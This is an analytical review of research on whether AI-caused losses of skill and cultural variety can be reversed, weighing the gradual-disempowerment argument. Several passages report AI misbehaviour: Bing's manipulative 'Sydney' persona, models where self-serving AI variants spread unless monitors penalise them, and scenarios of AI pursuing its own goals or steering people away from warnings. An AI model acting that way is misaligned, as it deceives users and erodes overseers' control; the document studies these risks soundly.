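Later work gives stronger evidence that AI makes creative work more alike than that this sameness lasts. In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) pooled 19 studies and found that people who create with AI produce slightly more similar work. Their conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the difference at a third of a standard deviation. A few of the studies also tested people on new tasks afterwards, and some of the sameness carried over. The two researchers told Dolan (2026) that this evidence is preliminary, as reported in *Real-world evidence shows generative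 AI is making human creative output more uniform*. Dolan adds that the pooled studies mostly concern text and include too little on tools for composing music, so they are a weak guide to what would happen to wedding songs.

People may be able to keep their variety without giving up AI. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that a group's variety falls as more of its members adopt the same AI agent, and that using more varied agents in smaller steps helps to preserve it. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), the metaphors people wrote were less varied when AI supplied the ideas, but variety stayed close to normal when people had the ideas and AI only polished them. Both studies looked at preventing a loss of variety, not reversing one. A group whose members already have the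 same ideas might need more than a change of working habits.

### Skill and patience

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. One group worked through a set of problems with an assistant based on GPT-5, which had the solutions and would give them on request. The other group had no AI. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. The session took about 15 minutes. Participants could skip problems without penalty, so the researchers used skipping as a measure of giving up.

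| Experiment | People analysed | Solved unaided: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first row exaggerates the harm. The researchers dropped people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but a weak participant with AI could pass that cutoff by copying the AI's answers. In the second experiment, they screened everyone beforehand without AI. The gap in solving shrank from 17 points to 6, and the gap in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

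The damage was concentrated among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the difference may partly reflect what kind of person asks for answers, although the groups had done about equally well beforehand.

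Liu, Christian and colleagues offer their results as evidence for gradual disempowerment and warn that losses built up over years would be "difficult to reverse". Their experiments did not test reversal. Participants took the final problems immediately after losing the AI, and the researchers did not test them again the next day.

The skipping still bears on whether people can go back to working without AI. In Lambiotte's model, a population can stay dependent on AI because people who quit using it lose patience before their skill returns. If a spell with AI lowers patience for months, quitting is harder than the loss of skill alone would suggest. But if people were only annoyed at losing its help mid-task, the effect might be gone by the next day.

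Another randomised experiment, reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), found no such harm. Part of the gain from using AI carried over to a follow-up exercise without it, including for people with less education. That exercise also came straight after the main task and did not require the same skills, so the researchers avoid calling the gain "learning".

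Such results are easy to misread, because people usually get better at a task by repeating it. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026), which calls the evidence of deskilling "nascent", proposes a stricter measure:

skilling effect = unaided performance after using AI − what the same person's unaided performance would have been without ever using it

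A negative result means that someone has less skill than she would have had without AI, even if she has improved. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a pattern of this kind with logic puzzles. People who had used AI in the middle phase scored well below what their middle scores predicted once they no longer had it. Part of that shortfall is expected because AI had raised the middle scores. Participants also chose whether to use AI, so those who used it may have differed from those who didn't.

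### What happened to the doctors

The best-known study of lost skill concerns colonoscopy, where doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published it in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, and Zhou (2025) gives a careful account of it in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres introduced an AI tool that marks suspicious spots on the screen, then used it on some days and not others. Budzyń's team compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived and the three months after. Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the tool arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

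A drop of six points matters to patients, but AI may not be the cause. The two groups of patients differed, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The average number of adenomas per patient also fell, though not by enough to exclude chance, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre (2025) that the number of colonoscopies had nearly doubled after the tool arrived, from 795 to 1,382, so a heavier workload might explain the drop. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

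The doctors in the Polish study also kept using the AI for other patients throughout. The study therefore shows how they worked on days without it, but not whether their skill would have recovered if the AI had been permanently withdrawn.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) took the AI away from the doctors they studied. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics examined 5,013 patients in three successive phases, and the researchers recorded how often the doctors found a polyp (any growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres.

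| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen's team found no significant change in either group from the first phase to the last. They suggest the Polish loss may have been temporary and that such losses fade once the AI is gone.

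This is the best evidence so far of doctors coming through a withdrawal unharmed, but it has weaknesses. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. They also found no more polyps with AI than without, so perhaps they had never relied on it and had nothing to recover from. The less experienced doctors had about 17 months of extra practice between the first phase and the last. They might have improved more without AI, so their steady results could still be a loss by the stricter measure. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

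A third study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), took place in a hospital that put AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. The doctors kept using it in those rooms, much as in Poland, but their detection rate did not decline among the 2,356 patients they examined without it. So it is still unclear whether there was a loss to recover from.

This evidence isn't about culture, but it does show what helps a community notice a loss. Norway's national registry records how often doctors find polyps, so a hospital could see its standards falling and act, whereas nobody in the imaginary village counts how many people can still sing in tune.

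Park and colleagues used the Polish decline as one of four cases for estimating how fast people forget. The others were pupils who scored 17% lower in an exam after four sessions of practice with GPT-4, people whose spatial memory declined with the use of satellite navigation, and airline pilots, 38% of whom failed basic tests of awareness after long reliance on autopilot. The estimated rates differ by a factor of about 25, with the pilots' motor skills fading slowest and exam knowledge fastest. Recovery in Lambiotte's model depends on how quickly people relearn, but all four cases measure only decline.

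### The rise and fall of "delve"

In the spring of 2024, researchers pointed out that words such as "delve", "intricate" and "showcasing" had become suspiciously common in scientific papers since ChatGPT's release. The response is the clearest example so far of a community pushing back. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) counted words in the abstracts of 1.29 million papers posted on the preprint server arXiv from 2018 to 2024. Use of these words began to decline in April 2024, within weeks of the warnings.

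Other researchers had attributed the decline in these words to the new version of ChatGPT that came out in May. Geng and Trotta reply that the decline started too early for that, and that the words had acquired a bad reputation. Authors could edit them out or tell the AI to avoid them. When Geng and Trotta told a small OpenAI model to avoid four of the words, it used them less often but did not drop them completely.

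ChatGPT's less noticeable word choices kept spreading. Use of "significant" and "additionally", which ChatGPT also favours, continued to rise, while use of "is" and "are", which it tends to avoid, continued to fall. Geng and Trotta had identified these words too, but in a paper that drew far less attention, and readers are unlikely to think a sentence was written by a machine because it contains "significant".

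Scientific prose returned only partly, at best, to its earlier state, but the episode is better evidence that people can revise a change they dislike. Thousands of authors learned of an unwelcome change, judged it and altered their habits without any ban or central decision. They could do this because they knew exactly which words to avoid, already knew how to write without them, and each had a reputation to protect. Few changes in values or beliefs can be identified so precisely.

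Authors may remove the telltale signs of AI from their writing and still use AI. *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg, 2026) models an author who decides how much of a text to hand over to AI and how much to edit afterwards. She wants a good text for little effort, and is penalized if readers or software take it for AI writing. In the model, the telltale signs become more common or stay level when AI arrives, and become less common or stay level when detection begins. Her use of AI, however, can rise or fall in response to detection. Suppose she disliked AI drafts because they were full of "delve". Once detection forces her to edit out such words anyway, they no longer count against the drafts, and she may let AI write more.

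Jagadeesan and colleagues also found that words in arXiv abstracts rose and then fell in use more often in the ChatGPT years than in earlier periods of the past decade. New habits also keep appearing. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) is about the rise of antithesis, or setting one idea against its opposite, in papers on language technology. If authors remove each sign of AI writing once it becomes well known, their prose may seem to have recovered while AI writes more and more of it.

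### Italy's weeks without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy banned ChatGPT over data privacy, and OpenAI blocked users there for about four weeks. Economists compared Italians with their neighbours, and *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) reports a "sizable but short-lived" fall in output. The fall ended because people found ways round the block. Use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose in the days after the ban.

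Output recovered because Italians had regained their AI, so the episode is weak evidence of how well they could work without it. It does suggest that one country will find it hard to withdraw a tool that its neighbours keep. The block was also incomplete. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) points out that programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, an assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology. Although ChatGPT was only four months old, some Italian developers were already complaining online that they had lost an essential part of their daily routine.

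*Beyond Code* (2025) uses the same episode with a design that would suit a study of reversal. It compares software developers in Italy before, during and after the ban with developers in France and Portugal, who kept ChatGPT throughout. If the Italians' behavior after the ban differed from their behavior before it, beyond any change in the other two countries, the ban would have had a lasting effect. But a few weeks of programming would be limited evidence about a whole culture.

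The ban also tested only part of the capacity to revise. A government had the power to act, but the public had not debated whether to live without AI or agreed to try. People who had chosen the ban might have been less eager to get around it.

### Feedback between people and models

In all these cases the AI stayed much the same while people reacted to it. Over longer periods, people and AI could change each other. Language models learn from what people write, and people then learn from the models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), by Tianyi Qiu and co-authors, argues that this loop strengthens beliefs people already hold, reduces their variety and may eventually lock a whole population into false ones.

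A simplified example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose the villagers think it 60% likely that live singing at a wedding brings bad luck, or odds of 3 to 2. An AI trained on their conversations gives the same odds. If they treat its answer as independent evidence, they multiply the two odds and get 9 to 4, or 69%. Each time the AI is retrained on their new opinion and they ask it again, their confidence rises, first to 84% and then to 96%, although they have no new evidence about whether the singing brings bad luck.

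The paper uses a formal model of this kind, simulations, and records of how people used GPT models. In the records, the variety of ideas dropped suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower. Qiu and co-authors describe this as the first real-world evidence for the loop. The drop fits their hypothesis, but a new version may also attract different users or encourage different uses, and either could reduce variety without changing anyone's beliefs.

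The drops are also weak evidence about irreversibility, because nobody took the new versions away. The paper counts beliefs as locked in when they hold a "dominant and persistent position", a much weaker condition than never changing again. The villagers in the example could still give up their belief if one of them recorded a few hundred weddings, with and without singers, and checked how the marriages turned out.

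Feedback would do the most harm where people let AI judge for them. *Who's in Charge?* gives a rough idea of how common this is now, based on 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. It estimates that roughly one conversation in 1,300 has a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality, which would be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Conversations where the harm visibly happened were rarer. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. Software development made up around 40% of all use and carried little risk.

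These figures concern the capacity to judge, so they are more relevant to revision than a count of similar ideas is. But the study covers only single conversations, not what happened afterward. A person whom Claude misled may have talked to a friend the next day and changed her mind, or may have come back to Claude every day for a year.

### From weeks to generations

Even a perfect version of these experiments couldn't settle the long-run effects, because the participants had skills from before they used AI. The students had been coming up with their own ideas for two decades before they used ChatGPT, and the Norwegian doctors had each performed at least 100 colonoscopies. Without AI, they fell back on what they already knew. A child who has always had AI has no earlier habits to return to, so taking it away would show only which skills she never learned.

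They also returned to surroundings that AI had barely changed. The students in the control group had kept working alone, and the doctors had colleagues and textbooks. But in the village, a couple who gave up AI music might find that no one they knew could sing. An individual can recover quickly in a culture that still has the old skill, but a culture that has lost it recovers slowly or never.

The studies are also too short to show whether recovery gets harder with time, which distinguishes a permanent loss from a long one. Testing this would require measuring the chance of recovery several times over decades. Liu, Zhou and colleagues measured twice after withdrawing AI, 23 days apart, and found a wider gap the second time.

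No study has yet measured a society's ability to revise its culture. The closest evidence comes from the writers who stopped using "delve", but they were professionals correcting a detail of style, and each could do it alone. A proper test would follow communities that wanted a larger change and had to agree on it, comparing those that had used AI heavily for years with those that had used it little. Communities that use little AI are becoming harder to find, and those that remain, such as the Amish, differ from everyone else in many other ways.

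## Which irreversibility the disempowerment argument depends on

Applied to culture, the argument that AI will permanently disempower people has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI displaces people in making, selecting and passing on culture.
2. People thereby lose influence over it.
3. The means of regaining that influence weaken too.
4. That weakening lasts.
5. So the disempowerment is permanent.

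*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), the longer version of a conference paper, sets out the early steps of the argument in six claims. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought. If AI removes that need, both pressures weaken, and people may end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. The six claims don't include a reason why people could never recover.

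The premises also don't fully support the conclusion. As with the village's songs, the loss is permanent only if the chance of recovery reaches zero or keeps shrinking fast enough. For the conclusion to follow, "that weakening lasts" must mean that the means of recovery disappear or keep weakening, which is a much stronger claim than that they stay weak.

### A lost culture does not settle the matter

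None of the premises is about an earlier culture. Losing a cultural state for good is not sufficient for permanent disempowerment. Japan's new rulers after 1868 could not have restored the samurai order, yet they went on revising the country's laws and schools. Such a loss isn't necessary either, since an AI that enforced the culture of 1990 would restore an earlier state while leaving people with no influence. Whether the village's lullabies are lost for good or completely archived therefore doesn't affect the conclusion.

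The conclusion depends on whether people can regain influence, so Sienicki and Sienicki require the loss of every realistic means of restoring it. They distinguish the influence people have at a given time from the probability that they will keep or regain it. People living under a military occupation that is about to end have little influence but a good chance of regaining it. People can also have influence but poor prospects of keeping it, if they still make most decisions but are losing the institutions they would need to correct a mistake.

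Premises 3 and 4 are thus claims about the capacity to revise. They are also the premises with the least evidence behind them.

### Losing leverage

The means of recovery may weaken partly because people lose their leverage as hosts of culture. If villagers in 1950 grew tired of a song, they could stop singing it, and within a generation it would be gone. An AI service can keep playing the song and training new models on it even if no one in the village still sings it.

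Kulveit and colleagues give an early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes slipped into a moody, manipulative character that called itself Sydney. People posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the articles became training data. A few lines of text could later push other companies' models into similar behaviour. But the companies now usually adjust their products to keep Sydney out, so people can still suppress such a pattern if they dislike it and control the models.

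*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models leverage as a bargaining problem in which people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in human hands. People are then better off than before AI if they get more than a quarter of the stock. An AI indifferent to their welfare will concede that much only if losing their work would reduce its output by more than a quarter. Once it could produce 80% as much without them, no division leaves both sides better off.

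People might still threaten to do damage, but the same threat gets weaker as AI grows. In the same example, an AI that needs nothing from people will concede a quarter only if they could destroy more than a quarter of what it can produce. Sabotage that destroys 30 units would take 30% from an AI economy producing 100, but only 3% from one producing 1,000.

Mohseni assumes that human leverage will decline, while accepting that new tasks for people might keep appearing. The model also measures how well off people are, which can differ from how much control they have over their culture. An AI could keep the villagers rich while giving them no say over their weddings. If AI has no goals of its own, the other party in the bargain is whoever controls it. For the village, that would be a music company, which has human owners and answers to courts.

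### Remedies that shift the burden

People who lose influence over culture might try to regain it through the economy or the state. Kulveit and colleagues expect such remedies to backfire by shifting the burden from one of these systems to another. If most people lose their wages to AI, a government can tax AI profits and pay everyone an income, but citizens then rely on a government that no longer needs their taxes. If people ask the state to restrict harmful AI-made culture, the state gains power over what they read and hear. If they strengthen democracy to keep the state in check, the views voters have absorbed from AI-made culture gain more influence over the state.

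The links between the systems can also carry harm directly. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to influence laws and public attitudes. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that these links work whether or not they serve human interests, so a loss in one system is likely to spread to the others. This can happen without anyone planning it, because companies resist regulation to protect future profits, states compete for military advantage, and people with AI partners want others to accept them.

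But the links between systems can spread a recovery as easily as a loss. If a union wins a limit on AI scripts, that may change what studios make, what viewers expect and what legislators are willing to propose. Mutual reinforcement explains why losses may occur together and why a remedy in one system can fail, but it doesn't show that the process runs in only one direction.

Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes how governments could lose expertise that is hard to rebuild. They respond to the most visible crisis and neglect long-term work. The analysts who did that work leave or move to emergencies, AI takes over more decisions because it is faster, and officials get less practice at making them. Eventually human expertise falls below a threshold where rebuilding it would mean taking money from AI systems that do the job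 more cheaply. Sahoo calls this a *capacity cascade*. In his simulations, institutions reach the threshold in 15 to 20 years, or in 25 to 35 years with measures such as a formal right to contest AI decisions.

Those dates depend on the rates and threshold Sahoo chose for the simulation, so they are not forecasts for any actual government. He calls recovery "structurally infeasible" because, he says, rational institutions will not pay for it. That makes the change irreversible only while spending stays below a certain level, and a voter who cared enough could demand that the government spend more. Sahoo proposes constitutionally protected budgets for maintaining human expertise.

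### Memetic capture

That voter has to want the change, and in *Memetic Capture*, Sahoo argues that AI could take away that desire as well as the means to act on it. He defines *memetic capture* as a process in which AI gradually displaces the ways communities produce, select, pass on and contest culture, until culture no longer mainly serves people and they can no longer recognise what has happened.

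People can tell when they lose their jobs or their votes stop making a difference, but when their tastes shift, they simply want different things. Boycotts and elections would be little help, because people use them to push back only when they feel that something is wrong. Sahoo concludes that societies must put safeguards in place before the capture happens.

Lost leverage and memetic capture are different dangers. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026), a mathematical study of a person who relies on an AI adviser, describes lost leverage as "goals intact and hands tied" and memetic capture as "hands free and aim moved". It analyses only lost leverage and leaves memetic capture for future work. A strong union or a right of appeal could help people who have lost leverage, but people whose goals have changed would not think of using either.

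Sahoo's account has two difficulties. Plenty of people do notice what AI is doing to culture and object to it, so by his own definition capture is at most partial. He also says that cultural capture spreads to politics and the economy, where he thinks people readily see their losses. If so, a captured population should eventually notice its lost wages, even if it never notices its cultural losses.

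Tom Davidson doubts the wider argument, but he gives the best answer to this in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, where he tries to make the strongest case for it. In his scenario, people come to think it is fine for AI to pursue its own projects with a growing share of the world's resources. They say they don't care what happens in twenty years, choose AI systems that play down the danger, and treat warnings from people with more truthful systems as attacks on their status. They would notice the missing wages but approve of how the money was spent.

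This scenario is coherent, and milder versions of each attitude already exist. But it includes a minority who use truthful AI and see what is happening, although in Davidson's account this minority shrinks as social pressure grows. For the loss to be permanent, these people would have to disappear or become powerless everywhere, and new dissenters would have to stop appearing among the young.

### Asking AI to hand influence back

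If AI follows people's instructions, they could presumably tell it to give their influence back. The village could ask its AI to find singing teachers, coach the children and play less music itself each year. AI can also widen people's choices before anything has gone wrong. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that digital tools have helped Indigenous peoples in North America spread cultural knowledge and strengthen ties between tribes.

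Davidson argues that a gradual loss of power would give people time to see the problem, and that they would have powerful AI to help them respond. Even if wages vanished, some people would own the machines, and governments could tax any income that AIs earned. He adds that a well-aligned AI, meaning one that reliably serves human interests, might increase people's control over the future, because people are often selfish and short-sighted. It could therefore be a mistake to refuse to hand decisions to such an AI.

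His opponents reply that AIs that obey individuals do not let humanity as a whole direct them. The villager's tutor obeys her, the song service obeys its company and the ministry's AI obeys the ministry, but nobody can instruct them all. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that people who let their AI act freely will outcompete those who insist on checking its decisions, so people would lose control even if every AI followed its instructions perfectly. He thinks that stopping this would take even more coordination than pausing AI development.

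Davidson doubts that the competition would be so fierce, because only a few states and companies lead in AI, they deal with each other repeatedly, and truthful AI could help them negotiate. He asks for concrete cases in which leaders who understood the danger would still have to accept their own ruin. The request is reasonable, and his opponents have not measured how strong the competitive pressure is. Governments did agree to phase out CFCs, but good substitutes were available, and the firms that switched did not have to give up a general advantage over their rivals.

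Mohseni discusses another problem, from bargaining theory. A party that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms once it no longer has to. If a company promised to return control of the village's festivals in twenty years, the village would need some way to enforce that promise then.

The AI also has to stay obedient. In Mohseni's model, AI variants that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, so AI stays aligned only while somebody reliably penalises the misaligned variants. Monitors, developers who retire bad systems, and customers who leave them could all do this, but they would be using the capacity to revise. If people stopped using that capacity because they trusted AI to restore it later, the AI might no longer obey them by then.

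The AI might also obey only a few people. Davidson thinks that if researchers solve alignment, extreme concentration of power among humans is about ten times more likely than the disempowerment of all humans. If power were concentrated this way, only the AI's owners could reverse the change. His reply is therefore a good argument that humanity would keep its influence, but it gives the villagers little reason to expect to keep theirs unless they are among the owners.

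### Resistance

Another possible objection is that people wouldn't let it get that far. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the loss worse and leave out the social mechanisms that would slow it. People interpret what is happening to them, form movements and provoke counter-movements. They also show *reactance*, the urge to win back a freedom they feel someone is taking away.

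English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023 American screenwriters went on strike, partly over AI, and won limits on how studios could use it. Jedlička points out that many people whose work AI now threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier workers were. Europe, China and the United States regulate AI very differently, and a "global and permanent" loss would require people to lose control in all three.

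He argues that the expectation alone of superhuman AI could cause a reaction strong enough to redirect AI development. He calls this a *social singularity*, by analogy with the technological singularity, the supposed point at which AI progress escapes human control.

Kulveit and colleagues consider revolt, but they expect AI to help governments predict and suppress it. Even totalitarian states have so far needed human police and soldiers, who could refuse orders that automated forces would carry out. Jedlička concedes that machine-breaking often had little direct effect, that a failed uprising can strengthen the existing order, perhaps permanently, and that humanity's past escapes may only reflect survivorship bias. His critique makes a smooth transition to disempowerment less plausible, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed.

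Resistance may also be weaker in culture than in work. The loom-breakers knew which machines threatened them. People feel reactance only when they sense a threat to their freedom, and Sahoo predicts that they won't sense the cultural one. The two theories can therefore be tested against each other. If young people raised with AI companions start to rebel against them, as Jedlička thinks some might, the loss is easier to notice than Sahoo supposes.

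### Whether the weakening would last

The arguments for lost leverage, shifted burdens and memetic capture all make it plausible that recovery would become harder, but they give much less reason to think it would keep getting harder forever.

Mohseni's model comes closest to supporting permanence, which requires a reason for the decline to continue. If AI's output keeps growing and people's ability to do damage does not, their threats matter less every decade. But this holds only if AI no longer depends on people and does not care about them. The model also assumes that people can't make themselves needed again or increase the damage they can do, for example by using AI of their own.

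Other claims of permanence concern something milder. Mowshowitz says there may be a "point of no return" after which people have no plausible way to keep control, although he thinks it is partly a continuum. He considers it possible that humanity passed this point in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its r1 model for anyone to download. He means that people may have had no way out that they were willing to take, but their willingness can change. *Who's in Charge?* describes gradual disempowerment as a "more permanent" form of the harms it found in conversations with chatbots, which makes sense only if "permanent" means long-lasting.

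Sienicki and Sienicki rightly require a claim of irreversibility to include evidence about what removes the realistic alternatives and why none will reappear. A failure to recover by a certain date shows only that people have not recovered yet. Nobody has supplied the required evidence for culture. Premise 4 is therefore a guess about technology and politics in the distant future, whereas premise 3 is a serious possibility that people can study and act on now.

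### Whether culture could do it alone

Sahoo calls culture the critical system because he thinks a bad culture leads to bad politics, then to bad regulation of the economy, then to more AI and a worse culture. Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as one of three systems, any of which can make the others worse.

To separate the two views, imagine a country where AI makes nearly all the culture, but people have secure incomes, elections are fair and the police obey the courts. If most people wanted their culture back, they could vote for it, pay for it and probably get it. Culture alone could therefore make the loss last only if it stopped people from trying to reverse it. The economy and the state mainly affect whether an attempt succeeds.

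The recovery rate is the chance of trying to recover times the chance that an attempt succeeds, so the two kinds of damage multiply. The figures in the table are invented.

| What has gone wrong | Chance of trying per decade | Chance of success | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 50% | 80% | 25 years |
| Culture has changed what people want | 1% | 80% | 1,250 years |
| People have lost economic and political power | 50% | 1% | 2,000 years |
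| Both | 1% | 1% | 100,000 years |

Culture can do as much damage as the other two systems together, and all three combined do far more than either culture alone or the other two, which supports the point that the systems reinforce each other. But because the chances stay constant in every row, even the worst case ends in recovery if people survive.

For culture alone to make the loss permanent, the chance that people try to reverse it would have to keep falling in every country and every generation. Sahoo observes that AI-made culture crosses borders easily, so there might be no foreign examples left to inspire anyone. Yet children have often rejected what their parents loved, and in a free and prosperous country a small group of dissenters can start a school or a choir without asking permission. Culture by itself could probably cause a very long loss, but a permanent one would also require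 something that keeps defeating these dissenters, such as a state that suppresses them or an economy that leaves them penniless.

### Why lost cultures matter anyway

Even so, people worried about AI have two good reasons to keep caring about the loss of old songs instead of concentrating only on power.

The first complaint is that losing something unique can be bad in itself, whether or not people lose influence. When the last speaker of an unrecorded language dies, the language and its ways of joking and praying are lost, even if her grandchildren are free, rich and in full control of their lives. This complaint doesn't assume that AI will take power, so AI could cause many such losses even if every fear about disempowerment turns out to be wrong. It is also much easier to prove that these losses are permanent, because that doesn't require forecasting politics far into the future.

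People also need old cultures to revise the present one. *Memetic Capture* compares cultural diversity to biodiversity, since both keep one failure from bringing down everything else. Chin and colleagues similarly say that humanity has been resilient because its many parts did not all fail in the same way.

Simple arithmetic shows why the analogy with biodiversity might hold. Suppose a society finds that something has gone wrong with how it raises children, and that each living tradition has a 5% chance of containing a workable alternative. With a hundred independent traditions, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. With ten, it is 40%. If all hundred have learned from the same few AI models, they may share the same blind spots and give the society no better chance than a handful of independent traditions would.

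People can also invent alternatives, and archives preserve some of what earlier people knew, so losing any one tradition will rarely severely weaken the capacity to revise, though losing most of them might. Old letters, novels and recordings are especially useful against memetic capture because they show people inside a changed culture what others once wanted. A teenager who has never heard anyone complain about AI music might find the complaint in her great-grandmother's diary. She would learn from it that there was something to decide, even though it wouldn't prove her great-grandmother right.

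### What would count as evidence

Several of these disputes are partly about facts that people could observe over the coming decades.

| Disputed claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The means of recovery weaken | As AI's share of culture grows, communities that try to reduce it succeed less often and pay more | Their success rate holds steady or rises |
| A changed culture hides the loss | People seem content with AI culture until they spend months with an alternative, and then want to keep it | Heavy users complain as much as light users, or try an alternative at length and go back |
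| Obedient AI could not hand influence back | Organisations that return decisions to people, with AI's help, lose to their rivals and give up | They keep it up for years, or their rivals agree to do the same |
| Resistance would fail | Strikes and laws win limits on AI that soon lapse | The limits last and spread to other countries |
| The weakening lasts | Success rates keep falling for generations, under very different governments | They level off, or a society regains control after a generation without it |
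| Culture is enough by itself | People with secure incomes and fair elections stop trying to change a culture that harms them | Attempts stop only where people have also lost money or political power |

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring, among other things, the share of popular content that people make and how common close relationships with AI are. These measurements bear mainly on premises 1 and 2 and, like Sahoo's index, would not show whether people could reverse the change. Neither would counting how often people defer to AI. *Who's in Charge?* points out that deference is harmful only when it distorts someone's beliefs, values or actions.

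The test for hidden loss also has a gap. If capture were deep enough, people might try the alternative for months and still not see what anyone had valued in it. The test could not distinguish their indifference from an informed preference for AI. Researchers could partly address this by comparing people who grew up with different amounts of AI, but only while such people still exist.

Premise 4 is the hardest to test, since the evidence would take generations to appear and might come too late to use. Trial periods without AI could give an earlier warning. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend that organisations keep human expertise and practise working without AI, so that delegation stays reversible in practice. A public broadcaster, for example, could make its programmes without AI for one month every year and publish the cost. If the cost rose each year, viewers would know that going back to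 production without AI was getting harder while it was still possible.
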